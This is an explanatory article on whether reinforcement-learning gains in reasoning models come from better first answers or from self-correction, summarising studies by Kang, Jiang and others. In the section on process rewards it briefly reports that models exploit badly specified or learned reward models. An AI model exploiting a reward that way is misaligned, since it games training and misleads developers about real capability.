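# Where accuracy gains in RL-trained reasoning models come from: better first answers or self-correction

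## How reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model, and what counts as a first answer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long solution, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its final answer. Developers build such models largely with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts many problems and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI reported that its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school contest, during one RL run.

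In many of these traces, the model reaches an answer, writes "wait", tries a special case or redoes a sum, and then states an answer again. Training could therefore have produced a gain like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 62 points by making the first answer right more often, or by making the later checking better at correcting wrong answers.

Here is a short invented trace. The problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5.

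> 1. There are 33 multiples of 3, since 3 × 33 = 99.
> 2. There are 20 multiples of 5.
> 3. Some numbers are in both lists, so I have to take those out once. They are the multiples of 8. Actually no, of 15, and there are 6 of them.
> 4. So the count is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.
> 5. Wait, let me check this on a smaller range. Up to 15 the numbers are 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15, which makes 7. The same method gives 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. Good.
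> 6. The answer is 47.

Line 4 contains the first candidate answer. A candidate answer is any value the model states in a trace that would answer the question, whether or not it is right. The 33 in line 1 does not qualify because it counts only the multiples of 3. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to find candidate answers line by line, and told it to include any line one trivial step short of an answer. By their rule, "33 + 20 − 6" would count even if the reasoning model never calculated the result.

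Line 5 is a reflection, meaning the text between one candidate answer and the next. It is confirmatory because the answer is 47 both before and after it. If the model had answered 53 in line 4 and then fixed the double counting in line 5, the reflection would have been corrective. The change from 8 to 15 in line 3 is a step-level correction, because it comes before the model has stated any candidate answer. "Wait" and "actually" are both revision markers, words that introduce a recheck, but in this trace only "actually" comes with a change.

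### Pretraining, imitation and outcome rewards

Training a reasoning model begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was built from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to the *DeepSeek-R1* report, that text included a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined six pretrained models and found that all of them could solve some mathematics problems before any RL.

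Many developers then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate given solutions token by token. For reasoning models, these solutions are often traces from a stronger reasoning model, and the model being trained learns their style as well as their content. For DeepSeek-R1, the successor to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI collected thousands of traces with correct final answers and had human annotators and another model rewrite them in a conversational first person. DeepSeek-AI preferred traces that included reflection and verification, and it cautions that the finished model's vivid style mostly reflects this engineering. So a model trained with SFT may write "wait" just because its examples contained the word.

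Outcome RL rewards a solution only for a correct final answer. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) calls it a standard way to train reasoning models. On mathematics problems, DeepSeek-AI gave a reward of 1 if the model's final answer matched a reference answer and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could also receive a reward, unrelated to correctness, for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required tags. Training runs also set a token budget, the maximum length a model may write. An unfinished solution scores zero whatever it contains, as Yang points out.

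The starting model of an RL run is the model that the run is applied to. RL applied to a pretrained model that has had no SFT is called zero-RL, and *RLVER* (2025) explains the "zero" as the number of supervised steps before RL. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case. Zero-RL makes it easier to trace where a behavior came from. If a model rechecks its answers after zero-RL, it cannot have learned to do so from SFT examples, though it may have learned to during pretraining.

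### What the reward reinforces

A common algorithm for outcome RL is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of solutions to the same question, and a checker scores each of them 0 or 1. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each solution *i* by comparing its reward with the rest of the group:

advantage of solution *i* = (reward of *i* − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

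Training raises the probability of the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage. Other terms in the formula keep each update small. DeepSeek-AI used groups of 16 solutions. If 4 of the 16 are right, the mean reward is 0.25, each right solution gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes, the group provides no learning signal.

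RL of this kind can therefore only start from problems that the model already solves now and then. Two standard measures describe how often that is. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled solution is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* is. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p* on each independent try,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* = 0.05 on each attempt, its pass@1 is only 0.05 but its pass@16 is about 0.56, so more than half of the groups of 16 attempts would contain a success to learn from.

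In practice nobody knows *p*, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns that putting an estimate of it into this formula gives values that are too low on average. The remedy is to draw *n* solutions, count the *c* correct ones, and work out how likely it is that *k* of the *n*, picked without replacement, would all be failures:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

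where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 2 correct solutions out of 10, this puts pass@5 at 0.78, where the simple formula gives 0.67. A benchmark score averages such figures over its problems. Pass@1 can rise while pass@k at large *k* stays where it was, which happens when training makes a model more dependable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

The reward doesn't show which part of a solution earned it. GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage, and *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) observes that this includes both pivotal deductions and filler. In the invented trace, the sum in line 4 and the check in line 5 would get the same advantage, although the check changed nothing. If the model had instead first stated 53 and then corrected it to 47, the update would make both the wrong 53 and the correction more likely.

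Some of this averages out over many groups. If solutions with a recheck are correct more often than solutions without one, training makes rechecking more frequent. This happens even if rechecking merely tends to appear in solutions that were going to be right anyway, so an increase in rechecking is weak evidence that it helps.

A process reward, which scores each step separately, would give finer credit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes process rewards as harder to collect and easier for a model to exploit when badly specified. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them. According to *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), nearly all current methods with checkable rewards still apply one advantage to the whole solution.

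Trace length is no better as a sign of useful checking. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that zero-RL increased both accuracy and response length across a range of pretrained models, but the extra length need not have caused the extra accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that wrong solutions tend to grow because GRPO's original formula divides each solution's contribution by its length, which gives a long wrong solution a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one.

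### Splitting final accuracy

To find out where a gain came from, one has to compare the first candidate answer in each trace with the final answer. First-answer accuracy is the share of traces whose first candidate answer is correct, and final accuracy is the share whose final answer is correct. Apart from traces that were right both times or wrong both times, there are only two kinds. Some began wrong and ended right (repaired), and some began right and ended wrong (spoiled). So

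final accuracy = first-answer accuracy + share repaired − share spoiled

The last two terms together, repaired minus spoiled, are the net correction.

In an invented example, a starting model produces 100 traces, and the first candidate answer is right in 60 of them. Later reflection corrects 5 of the 40 wrong traces and spoils 2 of the 60 right ones, so the final accuracy is 60 + 5 − 2 = 63%. A trace that states the right answer but runs out of tokens while rechecking it counts as spoiled. A trace that never reaches a candidate answer counts as wrong for both the first answer and the final one.

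Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, reported all four quantities for a model that answered competition mathematics problems and was then told to answer them again. Before any special training, 52.6% of its first answers were right. On the second attempt, the model repaired wrong answers to 4.6% of all problems and spoiled right answers to 15.8% of all problems, which gives 52.6 + 4.6 − 15.8 = 41.4%, the second-attempt accuracy they reported. Some papers, such as *S²R* (2025), instead give the share of wrong first answers that a model repairs and the share of right first answers that it spoils. By those measures, the same model repaired about 10% and spoiled about 30%, and both figures must be converted to shares of all problems before they can be used in the identity.

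A negative net correction, meaning that revision spoils more right answers than it fixes wrong ones, was a familiar result at the time. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review their answer, and answer again, with no outside hint about whether they had been right. On a sample of grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer on such problems, but its changes more often turned a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right.

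The same researchers also ran a version in which they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the answer was correct, and GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. Stopping there prevents revision from spoiling a correct answer, but it requires already knowing the answer. The models in the study date from 2023, before outcome RL had produced models that write long traces and recheck their answers unprompted, so we can't tell from this result what such models do.

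Now suppose RL improves the invented starting model as follows.

| Out of 100 traces | Starting model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong first answers repaired | 5 | 6 |
| Right first answers spoiled | 2 | 1 |
| Final answer right | 63 | 77 |

Applying the identity to both columns and subtracting gives

gain in final accuracy = change in first-answer accuracy + change in net correction

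which here is 14 = 12 + 2. Most of the gain lies in the first answers.

The model became noticeably better at correcting itself. It repaired 5 of 40 wrong answers (12.5%) before training and 6 of 28 (about 21%) afterwards. Better first answers leave fewer mistakes to repair, so an improvement in correction skill can add very little to total accuracy. The identity measures how much correction contributes to accuracy, so measuring skill also requires the repair rate among wrong answers.

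Step-level correction is harder to classify. When the model in the invented trace changed 8 to 15 in line 3, it corrected itself in the ordinary sense, but the identity counts only a right first answer. The classification depends on when the model commits to an answer. If a model wrote "so the answer is 53", noticed the double counting and changed to 47, the trace would count as repaired, but if it noticed the same mistake a line earlier, before stating a total, 47 would count as a right first answer. In the extreme case, RL could teach a model to do all of its checking before it states any answer. First-answer accuracy would then rise and net correction would fall to zero, even though the gain came from checking. A gain in first-answer accuracy can therefore include a good deal of self-correction that happens before the model states an answer.

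The identity makes two rival expectations testable. If RL mainly teaches models to repair their answers, net correction should account for much of the gain. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, which introduced the reasoning model o1, can naturally be read this way, since it says that through RL "it learns to recognize and correct its mistakes". So can the "aha moment" that DeepSeek-AI reported in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The other expectation is that first-answer accuracy accounts for nearly all of the gain, because a right first answer already earns the full reward if the model leaves it alone, and revising it only risks spoiling it. Kumar and colleagues found that training for correction can collapse in this way, with the model learning to make the best possible first attempt and then only superficial edits or none. Huang and colleagues had earlier asked why a model that can correct its answer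 doesn't give the correct one to begin with.

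## What eight reasoning models do after their first answer

To measure how much accuracy depends on later correction, Kang and colleagues collected traces from eight reasoning models released in 2025. Four were trained with reinforcement learning: DeepSeek-R1-0528 (an update of DeepSeek-R1), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Mistral's Magistral-Small-2506 and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL. Kang and colleagues class the other four as distilled, meaning they learned by imitating stronger models' traces. These are Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and three small models that DeepSeek-AI made by training Qwen and Llama models on traces from its own models.

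Each model generated 3,427 traces on five mathematics benchmarks. It attempted 60 AIME problems, half from 2024 and half from 2025, 32 times each. It also attempted 83 problems from the AMC, an easier contest in the same American series, four times each, and 675 Olympiad Bench problems and 500 MATH-500 problems once each. The AIME therefore supplies 56% of the traces but fewer than 5% of the problems. Kang and colleagues pooled all the traces when counting reflections, but weighted the five benchmarks equally when averaging accuracy.

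### Finding the answers inside a trace

The eight models produced more than 27,000 traces, too many to read by hand, so Kang and colleagues used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to extract the candidate answers. They gave it the problem and the reasoning model's numbered lines of reasoning, but not the written-up solution that follows. They instructed it to first determine what answer the problem requires and in what form, then list each line that gives an answer or leaves only a mechanical step to it. For example, if the problem requires a remainder after division by 1000 and a line contains N = 123456, the extractor records 456. It may add, round or reduce a fraction, but it may not solve an equation or work through cases. It lists an answer again each time the reasoning model restates it, and it includes a line when in doubt.

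Kang and colleagues judged correctness separately from extraction, using Math-Verify, a program that applies fixed rules to compare a value with the reference answer.

Four people then checked 426 extracted candidates from 100 randomly chosen traces. They accepted 94.1% as lines that presented an answer and 94.0% as the kind of value the problem asked for. When Kang and colleagues tried a second language model and a second set of instructions, the first candidate answer appeared at about the same place in the traces. But the four people saw only lines the extractor had picked out, so they could not notice an early answer it had missed.

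### Most rechecks change nothing

Once each candidate is marked right or wrong, there are five possible transitions from one candidate to the next:

- right to right
- wrong to the same wrong answer
- wrong to right
- wrong to a different wrong answer
- right to wrong

The first two are confirmatory and the third is corrective. "Confirmatory" therefore includes cases where a model rechecks a mistake and approves it.

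In all eight models, over 90% of reflections were confirmatory. Corrective reflections mostly made up less than 2%.

That 2% is a share of reflections, so it can't be compared directly with accuracy, which is a share of traces. A hypothetical set of 100 traces with five candidate answers each contains 400 reflections. If 6 of the traces begin with a wrong answer, correct it at the first reflection and then confirm the right answer three more times, only 6 of the 400 reflections (1.5%) are corrective, but correction has repaired 6% of the traces.

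In the real data, Qwen3-8B stated about five candidate answers per trace, the first plus about four reflections, so its 3,427 traces contained some 13,700 reflections. If 2% of those were corrective, about 275 reflections could repair up to 8% of the traces.

Comparing first and final accuracy avoids this problem. Each cell in the table below gives first-answer accuracy in percent, then the net correction in percentage points, and their sum is the final accuracy. The bottom row gives the average net correction across the eight models.

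| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | Olympiad Bench | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 72.5 + 0.0 | 65.0 + 2.9 | 89.2 + 0.0 | 74.3 + 6.0 | 93.1 + 3.1 | 78.8 + 2.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.4 + 2.1 | 74.5 + 2.5 | 87.0 + 2.4 | 67.7 + 5.8 | 90.9 + 3.0 | 79.3 + 3.1 |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 83.8 + 0.4 | 70.4 + 2.5 | 93.2 + 0.3 | 68.9 + 8.6 | 94.0 + 3.0 | 82.0 + 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.6 + 0.4 | 85.8 + 0.4 | 96.4 − 0.6 | 78.4 + 4.2 | 95.2 + 3.2 | 89.1 + 1.5 |
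| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3 − 1.2 | 33.8 + 1.6 | 76.4 + 2.8 | 59.0 + 5.3 | 85.2 + 5.6 | 61.5 + 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.5 + 0.8 | 33.1 + 1.2 | 81.0 + 0.6 | 60.7 + 6.7 | 84.4 + 4.6 | 62.3 + 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 + 0.4 | 67.9 + 2.9 | 91.6 + 1.2 | 72.7 + 7.6 | 92.2 + 5.2 | 81.2 + 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 76.2 + 1.7 | 66.2 + 2.6 | 92.8 − 2.1 | 71.5 + 3.4 | 92.3 + 2.6 | 79.8 + 1.6 |
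| Mean net correction | +0.6 | +2.1 | +0.6 | +6.0 | +3.8 | +2.6 |

Net correction, averaged over the benchmarks, is small but positive for every model. Kang and colleagues report a range of 1.4 to 3.5 points, while the rounded averages in their table range from 1.5 to 3.5. The four models trained with reinforcement learning gain 2.5 points on average and the four distilled models gain 2.7, so the first group shows no advantage in correction. However, the distilled models learned from other reasoning models' traces and may have picked up those models' habits.

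These figures describe finished models, and a small net correction at the end of training doesn't rule out a large change during it. The model that Kumar and colleagues told to answer again had a net correction of about −11 points. If training raised a model's net correction from −11 to +2.6, almost 14 points of its accuracy gain would come from better correction, mostly because it had stopped changing right answers to wrong ones.

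### How much of the trace comes after the first answer

Kang and colleagues write that reflections take up between 16.8% and 47.8% of a model's tokens, but the token counts in their table give a lower range. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B generated 894 of its 5,955 tokens (15.0%) after its first candidate answer, and Magistral generated 6,477 of 15,942 (40.6%). The other six models fall in between, so 15% to 41% is the safer range to quote.

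Kang and colleagues also report that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones, which looks like a poor use of effort. Six of the eight models stated more candidate answers on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME 2024. Magistral averaged 9.3 per trace on MATH-500 and 3.9 on AIME 2024. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and gpt-oss-20b stated slightly more on AIME 2024.

Qwen3-8B reflected more often on the easy problems in MATH-500 than on the hard ones in AIME 2024, but it wrote more after its first answer on the hard ones because each reflection was longer. It wrote 2,345 tokens after its first answer on MATH-500, or about 400 per reflection, and 3,676 on AIME 2024, or about 1,100 per reflection.

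### Where the correction appears

The gain in accuracy after the first answer differs widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B improved from 81.7% on its first answer to 82.1% on its final answer, a net gain of about 4 traces out of 960. On Olympiad Bench, it improved from 72.7% to 80.3%. On MATH-500, it improved from 92.2% to 97.4%, which cut its error rate by about two thirds. DeepSeek-R1-0528's error rate also fell by two thirds on MATH-500. The MATH-500 results alone would suggest that these models correct themselves very well.

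One explanation is that mistakes on easy problems are easy to find. A model will often catch an arithmetic slip when it redoes the sum, whereas a wrong approach to an AIME problem may give the same wrong answer every time. This would fit the MATH-500 results, but it fits Olympiad Bench less well. All eight models score lower on Olympiad Bench than on the AMC, yet their mean net correction is ten times as large on Olympiad Bench.

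The other explanation is measurement error. Olympiad Bench and MATH-500 together contribute three quarters of the average net correction, and they are also where a grader can most easily make mistakes. Their answers can be fractions, formulas, intervals or lists, while an AIME answer is always a whole number from 0 to 999.

The extractor could easily record corrections that never happened. If it mistakes an intermediate value for an answer, Math-Verify will usually mark that value wrong, and the trace will seem to start with a wrong answer and then correct it. About 6% of extracted candidates failed the human check. If first candidates fail equally often, about 6 traces in 100 have a wrongly extracted first answer. That error rate is too high to establish the effect under study, which averages 2.6 points.

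The extractor could also understate net correction by missing answers. If it overlooks a wrong first answer and picks up only the corrected one, a real repair goes uncounted. But it is instructed to include doubtful lines, which makes it less likely to miss answers and more likely to count lines that aren't answers, so extraction errors probably inflate net correction on balance.

Problems that ask for every solution are another difficulty. The example in Kang and colleagues' instructions asks for all primes *p* and positive integers *m* with 2*p*² + *p* + 9 = *m*². A model can find *p* = 5, *m* = 8 by trying small primes, but showing that there are no other solutions takes a good deal more work. If the extractor lists the line with *p* = 5, all of that work counts as reflection. In a problem with two solutions, a line that states only the first could count as a wrong answer, and the complete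 list as a correction.

The grading program also makes mistakes. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based graders, including Math-Verify, on answers to problems from four training datasets. When a grader accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time, but on average the graders accepted only 86% of correct answers. They can fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or 3 hours with 180 minutes. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) adds that Math-Verify can make mistakes on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers.

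Such a failure affects net correction only if the program treats the first and final answers differently. If it rejects both, both count as wrong and the difference is zero. But a model tends to write its final answer in the standard form and its first answer in whatever form it comes up in the working, so the program is more likely to reject a correct first answer than a correct final one.

In a smaller count, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, examined what DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, did after stating an answer. DeepSeek-R1 turned five wrong answers into right ones, but these were also false repairs, because all five only corrected formatting. QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

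### Stopping at the first answer

Removing the rechecks is a more direct way to find out what they contribute. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to read the problem and one sentence of the trace at a time, and to decide whether the sentence contains a candidate answer. They ran this detector while Qwen3-8B was reasoning, stopped the reasoning at the first positive result, and made Qwen3-8B give its final answer.

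This cut the average response from 15,125 tokens to 10,601, a saving of 29.9%, and average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. The earlier method had put Qwen3-8B's first-answer accuracy at 81.2%, so two quite different procedures agree to within half a point. The agreement is worse on the individual benchmarks (all figures are percentages):

| Benchmark | First answer, as extracted | Stopped at first answer | Stopped at first or third | Full trace |
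|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7 | 77.9 | 79.6 | 82.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 65.8 | 70.8 |
| AMC | 91.6 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 93.0 |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7 | 76.9 | 78.4 | 80.2 |
| MATH-500 | 92.2 | 94.4 | 96.0 | 97.4 |
| Average | 81.2 | 80.9 | 81.8 | 84.7 |

On Olympiad Bench and MATH-500, the model scored higher when stopped at its first answer than its extracted first answers did. This may be because some extracted answers were correct but misread or misgraded, while a stopped model writes its answer out properly. Measured by stopping the model, rechecking adds 3.3 points on Olympiad Bench instead of 7.6, and 3.0 on MATH-500 instead of 5.2.

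Two other things could produce the same pattern. With one trace per problem, some of the gap will be due to chance. A stopped model also writes a short solution before its final answer, where it may notice a mistake. Answers rarely changed at this point when Kang and colleagues cut traces at a candidate answer to make training data, with fewer than 0.5% going on to give a different one. But they had selected traces that stated the correct answer more than six times, so this result may not hold after a wrong first answer.

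On the AIME and AMC, the stopped model scored lower than its extracted first answers, probably because the detector sometimes fires too early. It checks each sentence without the rest of the trace, and a long AIME trace contains many sentences that could look like an answer. Stopping at one of these cuts off reasoning the model needed to reach an answer, so the 4.2-point loss on AIME 2024 probably overstates how much rechecking improves accuracy.

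Based on the two methods, real correction likely adds a few points for Qwen3-8B, and its gains on Olympiad Bench and MATH-500 are likely smaller than they appear in the first table, though not zero. Even if the true first-answer accuracy on MATH-500 is 94.4%, the full traces still remove more than half of the remaining errors.

Since rechecking helps on some problems and wastes tokens on others, Kang and colleagues trained a second small model to predict from the problem statement alone whether rechecking would help. They trained it on problems labeled by whether an earlier trace had contained a corrective reflection. Qwen3-8B stopped at its first candidate answer if the small model predicted that correction was unlikely, and at its third otherwise.

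This addition raised accuracy from 80.9% to 81.8%, recovering less than a quarter of the lost accuracy, and reduced the token saving from 29.9% to 24.5%. Either it is hard to predict from the problem statement which first answers will be wrong, or three candidates are often too few. Stricter and looser settings gave results ranging from a 12.0% token saving with 1 point of accuracy lost to a 40.7% saving with about 8 points lost.

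### A study in which later solutions do harm

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, reached a harsher conclusion. They divide a trace into a first solution and the subsequent solutions that the model works out afterwards, and they report that the later ones spoil more right answers than they repair wrong ones. They tested five models on AIME 2025 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers. Their table leaves out the cases in which the first and later solutions were both right, and the remaining three kinds add up to 100%:

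| Benchmark | Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 18.3 | 77.4 | 4.3 |
| AIME 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 16.7 | 76.9 | 6.4 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 15.5 | 79.1 | 5.4 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 79.9 | 7.1 |
| AIME 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 18.8 | 75.4 | 5.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16.0 | 81.1 | 2.9 |
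| GPQA-Diamond | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 15.3 | 81.4 | 3.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-8B | 14.4 | 82.7 | 2.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-32B | 14.1 | 82.8 | 3.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.2 | 77.9 | 0.9 |

In every row, right answers turned wrong more often than wrong answers turned right. But the omission makes the figures look more dramatic than they are. Jiang and colleagues describe the first column as the probability that later solutions mislead a model whose first solution was right. Calculating that probability requires dividing by all the right first solutions, most of which the table probably omits.

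Jiang and colleagues report a final accuracy of 61.1% for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. If the table describes the same traces and the later solution decides the final answer, the cases in the table make up about 41% of all traces. By this rough estimate, the first answer is right in about 65% of traces. Later solutions correct a wrong answer in 2.2% of traces and replace a right answer with a wrong one in 6.4%, a net change of about −4 points. The same calculation gives between −2 and −8 points for the five models. Kang and colleagues measured +2.9 points for Qwen3-8B on the same contest.

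Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the negative figure. Their method stops a model early and so discards most of its later solutions. It interrupts the trace at short intervals and asks for an answer with four different prompts, 12 times each. It ends the reasoning once the same answer makes up at least 60% of the responses to each prompt. If later solutions lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 4 points, discarding them should raise it to about 65%. Accuracy went from 61.1% to 61.3%, while the number of tokens fell by 45%. Across seven models and five benchmarks, early stopping alone never changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

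These figures need some caution, because one of them doesn't fit the reported method. Jiang and colleagues say they averaged three runs, but an average over three runs of 30 AIME problems can only move in steps of 1.1 points, so it cannot be 61.3%. The result is still plausible alongside the 3.8 points that Qwen3-8B lost when Kang and colleagues stopped it at its first answer, because a rule that waits for a stable answer lets the model continue in the cases where it might still change its answer.

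The results probably differ in sign because the two groups counted different things. Kang and colleagues compared the first candidate answer with the model's final answer, while Jiang and colleagues seem to have graded each solution within a trace separately. A model might solve a problem correctly, try a second method, get a wrong result, and then report the first answer. Comparing the solutions would show a change from right to wrong, even though the final answer was right.

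They don't explain how they counted the transitions in the table, but they graded this way in an experiment described in an appendix to their paper. They took correct solutions by Qwen3-8B, cut each one off at points between 10% and 80% of its length, and had the model write the rest again 100 times. The new answers were wrong 0.69% of the time after cuts in the first solution, and 14.9%, 21.8% and 18.0% of the time after cuts in the second, third and fourth. The position of the cut within a solution made little difference.

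Jiang and colleagues conclude that later solutions are fragile even when they are correct. But their samples are not comparable, because the figure for the fourth solution includes only problems on which the model wrote at least four. A model probably tries more solutions when a problem is hard, so the later figures may come from harder problems. The description also doesn't say where the rewritten text ended. If it ran to the end of the trace, rewrites that began in the first solution would usually have included later solutions, yet fewer than 1% of them ended wrong. If it ran only to the end of one solution, the test measures the reliability of single solutions. In either case, the result doesn't show that later solutions lower final accuracy.

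Two other differences could matter. Jiang and colleagues limited responses to 16,000 tokens, whereas Qwen3-8B averaged almost 23,000 on AIME 2025 in the early-stopping test by Kang and colleagues. A model could therefore have run out of tokens while rechecking a right answer, which counts as spoiling. But early stopping would have preserved those right answers, and it hardly changed accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a model can also pick the right option by luck and then switch to a wrong one after more reasoning, which is much less likely on the AIME.

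### When a model can still correct itself

FoE stands for "forest of errors", which is how Jiang and colleagues represent mistakes. If a model miscalculates a value and then uses it, the first error and the later ones that follow from it form a tree. A trace with several independent mistakes contains several trees. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B's first solutions contained an average of 6.9 trees, and its later solutions an average of 8.1.

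When Jiang and colleagues corrected a later error but not its source, the source led to at least one new error within the next 15 steps in 84% of cases. Correcting the source instead limited the tree to 42% of its uncorrected size. This helps explain why rechecks so often confirm a wrong answer. If the model checks its last few steps and leaves the early mistake in place, it will arrive at the same result.

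They also tested whether Qwen3-8B could fix an early mistake when told about it. They inserted a prompt signaling an error at different points in the trace and sorted the responses into three kinds. In a true correction, the model found and repaired the mistake. In a fake correction, it changed the wording but kept reasoning from the same mistake. In a refusal, it denied the error or left it alone.

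| Point at which the prompt came | True correction | Fake correction | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the first solution | 67.1% | 32.4% | 0.5% |
| During later solutions | 4.7% | 64.2% | 31.1% |

The 4.7% is what remains after the other two figures. The mistakes all came from roughly the first fifth of the reasoning, so a prompt in a later solution was also further from the mistake. The test therefore can't separate the effect of having already given an answer from the effect of distance. Either way, Qwen3-8B corrected itself far better while still working towards its first answer, and any correction at that stage counts towards first-answer accuracy.

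DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ can, however, correct many of their wrong answers when they are told how to reflect on them. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer, and deleted everything after that answer. They then gave the model instructions and examples for working out why the attempt failed, considering what would have happened otherwise, and changing the approach. The models now solved 43 of the 62. So at least part of the weakness comes from how the models recheck without such instructions, which is mostly by going over the same steps again. But Chen and colleagues used these instructions only on answers they already knew to be wrong, and a model that searches harder for mistakes may also change right answers to wrong ones.

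## Two models before and after reinforcement learning

Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after their RL runs, because traces from finished models can't show what training changed. Both models came from MiroMind AI, where most of the team worked. MiroMind-M1-RL-7B has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and MiroMind-M1-RL-32B has 32 billion. The researchers used the same answer extractor as for the eight finished models and again averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. The changes below are in percentage points.

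| | MiroMind-M1-RL-7B | MiroMind-M1-RL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | MiroMind-M1-SFT-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
| Change in first-answer accuracy | +7.7 | +4.6 |
| Change in net correction | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Change in final accuracy (sum) | +7.8 | +4.9 |
| First answers' share of the gain | 99% | 94% |

Both models improved almost entirely by getting the first answer right more often.

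The shares are imprecise because changes of 0.1 and 0.3 points are too small to distinguish from zero. If Kang and colleagues sampled as many traces here as in their analysis of finished models, and rechecking changed the correctness of about 5% of them, chance alone would give each change in net correction a standard error of about 0.6 points. The true change could then plausibly be as high as 1.3 points for the 7B model and 1.5 for the 32B model. Even at those values, correction would account for only about a sixth of the 7B model's gain and less than a third of the 32B model's.

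### How MiroMind AI trained the models

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built the 7B model in *MiroMind-M1* from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model specialized in mathematics. They first fine-tuned it on 719,000 traces that DeepSeek-R1 had generated for about 412,000 mathematics problems. They skipped this stage for the 32B model and started from a model that DeepSeek-AI had already trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. They then trained both models with RL on the same 62,000 problems.

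The RL algorithm is a variant of GRPO. It rewards a correct final answer but subtracts a penalty equal to the share of the trace inside a repeating loop, so this is not quite pure outcome RL. The response limit started at about 16,000 tokens for both models and rose to 32,000, then to 49,000 for the 32B model only. The 7B model's responses settled at 8,000 to 9,000 tokens under the first limit and grew past 13,000 once the limit rose.

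These rules may discourage long rechecking, since a model that runs out of tokens while confirming a right answer gets no reward. Li and colleagues also fixed the grading program, which had misgraded answers with units, percentages and constants such as π. They argue that rejecting right answers can lead a model to revise valid solutions. Training with a larger token budget or a less accurate grader might therefore change net correction differently.

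The benchmark scores that Li and colleagues published offer a check on the main result that doesn't depend on extracting first answers:

| Benchmark | 7B, before RL | 7B, after RL | 32B, before RL | 32B, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 70.8 | 77.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 45.0 | 57.8 | 52.1 | 65.6 |
| MATH-500 | 94.6 | 96.7 | 95.8 | 96.4 |

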